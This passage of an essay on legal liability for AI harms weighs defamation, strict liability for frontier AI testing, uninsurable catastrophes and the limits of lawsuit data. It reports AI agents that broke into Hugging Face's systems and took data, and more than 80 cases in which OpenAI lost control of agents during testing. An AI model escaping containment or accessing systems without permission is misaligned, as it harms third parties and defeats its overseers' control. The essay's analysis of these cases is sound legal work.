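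Even if every user could check an AI summary, that would do little for the person it falsely describes. Google's AI wrongly identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. A concert promoter who reads the summary can check it or just book somebody else. MacIsaac bears most of the harm, but he can't make the promoter check and may never learn that he lost the booking.

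Users can also win claims over AI products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal sided with a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, because tests found mistakes in about 10 percent of summaries and people make more than 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is right only if every search produces a summary. If a third do, it is about 5,300 a second. Most errors harm nobody, but the number that cause harm could still be large, which is one reason the German ruling could be so expensive for Google if it stands.

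### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Porcaro proposes a way to make AI companies pay without proof of carelessness, even when they have sold nothing. American law already imposes this kind of liability for a few activities, called *ultrahazardous* or *abnormally dangerous*, such as blasting with dynamite. A demolition company that blasts in a town must pay if debris lands on a neighbour's house, however careful it was. The rule comes partly from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English case about the burst reservoir.

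Strict liability can change whether a company does something, as well as how carefully it does it. Suppose that testing a new model earns a company $5 million but causes an average of $8 million of damage to other people, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, a company that takes those precautions owes nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $3 million, so it would cancel the test or find a safer way to run it.

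Many courts decide which activities qualify by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. No single factor is decisive. This is roughly how they apply to two familiar activities:

| Factor | Blasting in a town | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Yes | Yes in total, though low for each journey |
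| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Often |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Yes | Partly |
| Activity is not in common use | Yes | No |
| Place is unsuitable | Yes | No |
| Dangers outweigh the value to the community | Depends on the job | No, in most people's view |

Porcaro names the doctrine without working through the list, but his argument and the recent incidents bear on each factor.

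**Risk of harm.** OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This suggests further incidents are likely, though many of the 80 may have hurt nobody. It is harder to apply this rule to the agents at Hugging Face, which took data, because courts have traditionally reserved it for injuries and damage to property, as Porcaro acknowledges. He thinks courts might extend the rule, especially where a failure online causes physical harm. This objection would largely disappear if, for example, an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died.

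The break-ins have caused modest harm so far, but a court can also consider likely future harm. AI companies would struggle to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable, because their own executives have warned of one. The advocacy groups' complaint quotes several of them, including Amodei.

Porcaro's main claim is that safeguards for advanced AI are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers will remain however careful a company is. California, by contrast, alleges in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable and resulted from testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If ordinary care would have prevented the attack, negligence law can deal with it.

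A federal appeal court used this reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because he thought careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. An AI company that relied on his decision would have the awkward task of arguing that the break-in was preventable. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab has met the same problem, helps against a charge of unusual carelessness but supports Porcaro's view that care isn't enough.

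Driving is dangerous, but a careful driver who injures someone usually owes nothing, because courts don't apply strict liability to activities that most people take part in. Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk helps explain this, since drivers endanger each other about equally. More than a billion people now use AI, so a court could easily treat it the same way.

The best reply is to separate using AI from developing it. Every city needs blasting, but few people do it, so the *Restatement* treats it as uncommon. Likewise, only a handful of companies train and test the most powerful models. However, the Institute's newer *Restatement (Third)* describes electricity mains as in common use because they reach nearly everyone's home, even though a single company may run them. AI companies could claim that their systems are becoming similarly widespread. The comparison would suit an established chatbot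 much better than an experimental model that no customer has used.

Common use doesn't fully explain why cars escaped strict liability. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), when few Americans owned a car, a lawyer asked a Georgia court to class cars with ferocious animals, whose keepers must pay for the harm they do. The judges refused, saying the danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them". This is an early version of the argument that a dangerous tool is safe with a good operator. The argument is weaker for AI agents that break into another company's systems without being told to, because in this respect they are more like the animals than the cars.

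The same explosion may be acceptable in a desert but not in a town. For AI tests, the equivalent of a desert is probably a computer system that cannot reach anyone else's, while a system with internet access is the equivalent of a town.

**Value.** A court would have to weigh the benefits AI may provide, such as medical research and software, against its dangers. This is the easiest factor for the companies, though blasting is useful too and still carries strict liability. Under the newer *Restatement*, which drops value and place from the test, an activity carries strict liability if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

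On this evidence, the rule fits the testing of powerful new agents fairly well but everyday chatbot use poorly. The requirement of physical harm is probably the biggest obstacle, and a state legislature could remove it. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. That would protect OpenClaw owners' contacts but might ruin an owner who made one bad choice of settings.

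### When the damage is too large to pay for

Some opponents of AI regulation believe ordinary lawsuits are enough. In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told AI companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

This argument is serious when the harm is of ordinary size, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. But the threat of having to pay deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $500 billion loses no more in court from a disaster that costs $50 trillion than from one that costs $500 billion.

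According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that all insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. At $10 million per death, an event that killed 800 million people would cost $8 quadrillion, roughly 70 times what the world economy produces in a year. Hayenhjelm thinks nobody may impose this kind of risk, because nobody could repair the damage.

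The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, he would let courts add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. If an incident caused $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the extra payment would be $100 million. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe that could leave no court able to collect damages. However, a judge would need to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, which even AI companies can't yet do.

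### What lawsuits can't show about how often AI harms people

The number of lawsuits against OpenAI that California's courts have grouped together rose from 13 to 33 in ten months. ChatGPT may have harmed more people during that time, but the rise could also have come from publicity, law firms looking for clients, or families who only later found the conversations on a relative's phone. People sue when the harm is severe, they know whom to blame, and the defendant can pay. A patient whose diagnosis came late because of a chatbot's bad advice may meet none of these conditions.

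The death rate for motorcycles combines NHTSA's count of deaths with the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of miles travelled. Lawsuits provide neither kind of figure. If a chatbot had a billion users and no effect on their risk of suicide, about 90,000 of them would still die by suicide each year at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000. If it raised or lowered that risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year. Either effect is compatible with 33 lawsuits, which leave out any suicides a chatbot prevented because those families have no reason to sue.

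A verdict for the Raines would establish that ChatGPT probably contributed to one death, which is reason enough to compensate the family and perhaps to change the design. It would not establish how common such deaths are, because a court could reach the same verdict whether they were extremely rare or numbered in the thousands.

Litigation can sometimes uncover better figures, because investigators and courts can demand a company's records. California obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control that way, though it says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. Without the total number of tests, the figure doesn't show how often containment failed. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would be alarming. Even if there were only 80 in a hundred million, and containment nearly always worked, OpenAI would still owe an explanation to anyone affected.
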